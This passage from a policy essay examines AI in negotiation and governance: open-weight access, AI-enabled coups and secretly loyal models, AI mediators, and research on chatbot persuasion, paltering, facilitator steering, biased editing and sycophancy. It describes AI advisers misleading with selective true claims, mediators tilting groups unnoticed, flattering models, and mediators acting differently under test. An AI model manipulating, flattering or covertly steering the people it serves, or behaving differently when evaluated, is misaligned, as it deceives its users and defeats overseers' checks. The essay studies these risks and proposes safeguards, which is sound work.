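A government that wants access nobody can withdraw is therefore drawn to open-weight models, which have the weakest protection against misuse. The Decoder reports that AISI sees these models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but also recognises their benefits, including low cost and private use without sending data to the developer. GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model in Epoch AI's Firefox test, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that evaluators gave it, according to The Next Web's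 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Reiners suggests that the United States reassure Europeans by guaranteeing them access to its AI. The EU asked for this when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, but did not get even an informal guarantee. The G7 countries discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but Reiners says US controls have only tightened since. Washington might also want to break a guarantee later. The guarantee would be more believable if a copy of the model ran in Europe on sealed hardware that the United States could not switch off, though the developer would then worry about theft. No scheme for trusted partners would include China, which has to rely on its own models in any negotiation with the United States.

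A narrower tool would be enough for many purposes. A model that compares invoices or drafts clauses doesn't need to know how to build a virus, so developers could release the weights of small models trained for those jobs. This approach is less promising for the hardest negotiations, because the ability to plan and predict an opponent's moves, which is useful in negotiating a treaty, is also useful in staging a coup.

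Preventing a coup may not require giving everyone the strongest models. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing them with several independent institutions, auditing the models for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Courts, legislatures and auditors could use a full model on the developer's servers without being able to copy it. This would end one group's monopoly while keeping most restrictions on dangerous skills.

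Using several suppliers increases the chance that some AI systems are disloyal. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of building in a secret loyalty to the same plotter. If one supplier provides all of an army's AI systems, the plotter has a 10% chance of controlling them all. If three suppliers with independent risks each provide a third, the chance that at least some systems are disloyal rises to 27%, but the chance that most are disloyal falls to about 3%. An army would probably prefer three suppliers, provided the loyal systems could stop the disloyal ones.

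### Public help, shared mediators and limits on secrecy

Governments could pay for AI delegates for people who can't afford good ones, as some already do for defence lawyers. The model itself doesn't have to cost much. At the prices Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2, an agent that read 50,000 tokens and wrote 10,000 would cost 80 cents, about a third of what a buyer with a weaker agent lost per deal in Project Deal. Matching a company that spends a thousand times as much on preparation would be harder. People would also have good reason to distrust a government's delegate in a dispute with that government.

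Oversight bodies also need help, and Forethought suggests giving them AI systems that compare an institution's public statements with its internal records and flag contradictions, without showing most of the records to anyone. Its example is the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Forethought thinks the basic technology is good enough to start, and suggests trying it first with watchdogs that already have a legal right to the records. Continuous access would often need new laws, which the institutions might resist, and they could also feed the system false records.

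A shared mediator can reduce the harm from unequal delegates, because it works for both sides and can explain a proposal to the weaker one. It can't give a party much more than that party could get by walking away, so a poor country with no alternative may still have to accept bad terms. Neutrality between the parties also doesn't protect people outside the negotiation, such as the customers of a cartel whose members use a mediator to agree on prices.

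Outsiders would be better protected by a rule that let companies keep their data secret but made them disclose their agreements. Companies that used an AI inspector might have to register who they were, what the inspector would check and what would happen after a breach. Two AI developers could register a limit on training without revealing their code, but two manufacturers could hardly register a promise to charge $15, because that would reveal their price-fixing. Forethought similarly considers openly run AI facilitation one of the uses least prone to abuse.

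Such a rule would work best against large companies, which have auditors, employees who might report them and a lot to lose. Criminals and coup plotters could use an open-weight model on their own computers and register nothing. The authorities would need to search private systems to catch them, and a government could use that power against its opponents. Forethought sees the same dilemma in tools that match people with shared aims, because making the tools' data widely available invites surveillance, while keeping it completely private helps conspirators stay hidden.

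Forethought still expects that speeding up some of these tools would do more good than harm, though it calls this an open question. One of its reasons is that someone will build them anyway, perhaps with less care. This is a good argument for influencing their design and making sure many people get them, but a weaker one for having them sooner, because an early tool that only a few can afford gives those few a longer head start.

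## Persuasion and manipulation by the same systems

To find acceptable terms, a mediator works out what each side wants, what it believes and what wording it will accept. Someone trying to cheat one side would need the same knowledge. In Fearon's dispute over $100, each state had an even chance of winning a war and valued war at $30. Suppose state B wrongly thinks it has a 95% chance. It then values war at $75, and since A still wants at least $30, no split satisfies both. A mediator that persuades B its chance is 50% makes peace possible. But if the mediator persuades B that its chance is only 30%, B values war at $10 and accepts an offer of $15, half of what war was actually worth to it.

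Correcting B and cheating B take the same skill, and an aligned mediator may be working for A.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser whether to sign an inspection treaty, and seven of ten similar treaties have worked. An adviser that informs the minister describes all ten. One that persuades argues openly for signing, using claims the evidence supports. One that manipulates describes only the seven that worked and presents this as a neutral summary.

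A workable test for telling persuasion from manipulation is whether the method would still work if the listener could see it. An open argument would, but a false claim, a hidden omission, a concealed sponsor or calculated flattery would not. Some cases are unclear, since every summary omits something, and a lawyer may leave out the other side's best points because everyone in court expects it.

Checking each sentence is not enough to spot manipulation, because everything the adviser said about the seven successes may be true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) separates the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and it matters a good deal in the paper's experiments.

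### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

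The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. A model told to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to supply information moved them by 10.6. Storytelling and moral appeals did less well. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have feared most, added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring, and none from interaction, whereas in the larger study a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

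More persuasive models were usually less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, automated fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and six or seven of them (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

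The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product. A model pushed to produce many claims probably runs short of good ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on this study and on another about elections, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than truth.

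*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. People who initially opposed the candidate moved more. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. In Massachusetts, the effect reached double digits for a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had firm views about it.

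About a third of the effect on American voters remained a month later, and 36% to 42% remained in the British study. The chatbots in the election study had instructions to stick to facts, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country.

Until 2026 it was unclear whether AI could beat a skilled human persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's views, compared with a non-political chat.

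| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited one made about 12. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared under the limit, so it seems to come from the number of claims.

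### Whether truth has an advantage

Persuasive AI would be less dangerous if true arguments were naturally more convincing than false ones. The first hopeful evidence came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a three-round conversation with a model that either responded to their particular evidence or discussed something unrelated. The conversation about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later.

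The journal *Science* has since attached a warning to that study, in which Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data (*Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The basic finding looks sound, and it doesn't depend on people deferring to a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the method works even when they think they are talking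 to a human.

In their 2026 study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows how many points, on a 100-point scale, belief moved in the direction the chatbot argued.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
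|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the models were not instructed to be accurate, truth had no consistent advantage over falsehood in average belief. People who talked with the misleading version of GPT-4o also rated its arguments as stronger and found it less adversarial. Lying does not explain its persuasiveness. When promoting a theory, Claude changed people's beliefs more than Gemini did, although 41% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's.

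Several other results favour truth. Arguing against a theory produced very large changes of mind more often than arguing for it. With the first model in the table, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, misled participants' belief was about 6 points lower than before the experiment.

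People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The share who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after people heard the case against it, but rose by no more than 9 points with any model after they heard the case for it. These were mock posts that nobody published.

The clearest advantage for truth came from the accuracy instruction, which cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds and left the corrective effect roughly as strong as before. Part of the reason is that the model often stopped promoting the theory once it started listing accurate facts. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories even when it was told to promote them and had no accuracy instruction, and belief fell by 14 points.

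So truth can have the advantage, but this depends mostly on how developers build and instruct the model, and little on listeners' ability to protect themselves. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Even with the accuracy instruction, a misleading effect of 4.6 points remained, which Costello and colleagues attribute to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead.

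### From a survey to a campaign or a cabinet

In all these experiments, people agreed to sit through a conversation, usually for pay. A campaign has to find people willing to do that. If 2% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 13 points, the average voter would move by only 0.26 points. Opposing messages would then start to wear that away. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. (The human persuaders' effect had vanished.)

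Reach is not an obstacle in a cabinet, because if twenty ministers use the same adviser every day, it reaches all of them repeatedly. Nobody measured persuasion under those conditions in these studies, where most people had one or a few conversations. Ministers also know more than the participants did, have their own staff and hear from people who want the opposite. Knowledge gave participants a little protection from the AI. Its lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

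The fading of persuasion matters less when the decision it led to is hard to reverse. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers who had raised money for that charity before. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity already had the money from the first one. Likewise, a government that signs a treaty after a persuasive briefing may change its mind only when the treaty is hard to leave.

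The stakes were tiny, and a minister risks far more than a pound. The higher stakes should make the minister more careful, but they also give other governments a much stronger reason to spend money on persuasion.

### How a mediator can tilt a group

A mediator can influence the result without arguing for anything, by choosing whose point to repeat, which option to mention first and when to suggest that the group is ready to decide.

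*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 879 people who discussed, in groups of three, how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, although their job was only to help the discussion along. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator. They said it made the discussion more inclusive, although measurements of who spoke showed no improvement, and they trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator had steered the outcome. The analysis of steering was exploratory and needs to be replicated. But a single group probably couldn't have noticed the steering, because each group saw only its own discussion, and the researchers found it by comparing many groups.

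AI editing can also bias a discussion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still pushed the posts in particular directions, for example in favour of feminism and against atheism. One edit makes little difference, but the effect builds up when people keep reading and responding to edited views.

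In a simplified version of their mathematical model, everyone starts with the same opinion *x*₀. They keep returning to it with weight *λ*, and give the rest of the weight to what others appear to think. The AI's edits keep a fraction *m* of each opinion and replace the rest with the AI's own preferred position, *ν*. Opinion then settles at

*x*\* = [*λx*₀ + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)*ν*] / [1 − (1 − *λ*)*m*]

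Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, the AI leans towards 100, *m* is 0.9 and *λ* is 0.2. A single edit moves an opinion from 50 to 55, but the group eventually settles at about 64. Delegations that pass a draft treaty back and forth through one AI editor could drift similarly, though lawyers who compare versions line by line would catch some of it.

A short instruction can be enough to make a model favor one side of an issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain posts. On abortion, the feature provided supporting context more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones. Because X had published how the feature worked, the researchers were able to trace this difference to one guideline that X had given the model.

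Summaries give an AI system more room to choose what people see. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Participants' views and policy preferences moved towards the summary they saw. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 Americans and found that AI summaries tended to under-represent minority views. By contrast, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority views too much weight.

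*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 news summaries and found them broadly accurate and less politically biased than the original articles. Summarizing one article is easier than representing a divided group, though, because a reader can compare the summary with the article.

### Advisers that flatter

Flattery makes people more confident in what they already think. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had people talk to an AI model about a personal conflict. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A government that chose an AI adviser by asking officials which one they liked might well choose a flattering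 one.

Flattering AI advisers could prevent a deal without anyone intending it. Suppose two governments would each lose 10% of the value of a disputed prize by fighting, and each gives itself a 55% chance of winning. Their estimates add up to 110%, and the excess of 10 points is less than the total cost of 20%, so both would prefer some deal to fighting. If the advisers raise both estimates to 61%, the excess grows to 22 points and no deal is acceptable to both.

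Users can also get a model to accept a false claim by repeating it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a test of seven models in which users kept repeating a false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses accepted it. If each answer from the worst model were independent, a minister who repeated a false claim ten times would have a 73% chance of getting the model to accept it at least once. The best model would almost never accept it, so governments have good reason to test for this before choosing a model.

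### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

The instruction to use only accurate claims has the best evidence so far. It takes little effort to add, and attestation could let a rival verify that the program in use includes it. Its main weaknesses are that a model can still mislead people with true statements and that a manipulator can leave the instruction out. The manipulator doesn't need a leading model. In the 2025 British study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o.

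Negotiators could agree to limit the length and speed of messages from any AI system that addresses the other side. In the contest with human debaters, restricting the AI to short, slow messages removed its advantage. A system under a similar limit would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and the limit would not prevent misleading summaries, which are short anyway.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine seems to do little to stop it from persuading them. Participants in the election study knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it persuaded them anyway (Nature Asia, 2025). Vargiu and Nai still recommend disclosure, along with limits on political outreach and openness about what developers train models to do. Openness about training looks the most useful of the three to a government choosing an AI adviser.

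Tools for checking claims show some promise. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which a conversational style made people more trusting of false answers, and options for verifying the answers helped restore scepticism. That scepticism is useful only if people doubt false answers more than true ones.

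Forethought has sketched more ambitious tools. One would track each source's reliability and attach a warning to those with bad records. Others would trace a claim to its origin, or flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading. Automated checking looks feasible, since in the British study automated accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. An adviser that makes dozens of claims per conversation would soon build a record. But a reliability score would do little against paltering, because an adviser that described only the seven successful treaties would get a perfect score. The tool that flags misleading sentences would have to detect what was left out, which is much harder than checking what was said.

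### Testing advisers and keeping records

Forethought also proposes tests that compare AI systems on how well they avoid bias, flattery and manipulation. The experiments above suggest how to design them. Asking a model for its opinion is a poor test, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models expressed favourable views of atheism but still edited posts against it. The tester has to watch the model do the job. For a treaty adviser, the tester could simply describe the same dispute twice, with the countries' names exchanged, and see whether the advice changes. The tester would also need to argue with the model for a while, since a single question can miss the weakness that Hedrih describes.

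Letting each side choose its own adviser would also help. An adviser that works for B has a reason to point out what A's adviser left out, and AI can check 37 claims faster than a diplomat can read them. Corrections worked in the conspiracy experiments, which is encouraging, but those experiments did not test two advisers competing for a minister's attention. The corrections came straight after the persuasion, from a system that could already identify which claims were false, and nobody was arguing back.

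Separate advisers also won't remove a slant they share. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different developers had largely similar biases, possibly because they learned from much the same internet text. An American and a Chinese model might differ more on Taiwan than on how a treaty should treat small countries that have no adviser at the talks. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if only a few companies supply persuasive AI, those companies gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

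Open records of a mediator's proposals would let outsiders check whether it was steering the parties, but they conflict with the secrecy that helped the mediator prevent some wars in the earlier territorial dispute. A compromise would be to record every proposal, and the alternatives the mediator rejected, in a sealed log that auditors chosen by both sides could open later. This is still an idea, and the parties would have to agree in advance how long the log stays sealed.

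Auditors would learn very little from one negotiation. Suppose a neutral mediator gives each side 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 across disputes. Auditors would need about 60 disputes for an 80% chance of detecting a tilt of 5.5 points, the size of the largest shift in the charity experiment. Two superpowers will never negotiate 60 comparable treaties, but they could vet the mediator on hundreds of invented disputes before the real talks. The mediator might still distinguish these tests from the real talks, so each government would want people present who could negotiate without it.
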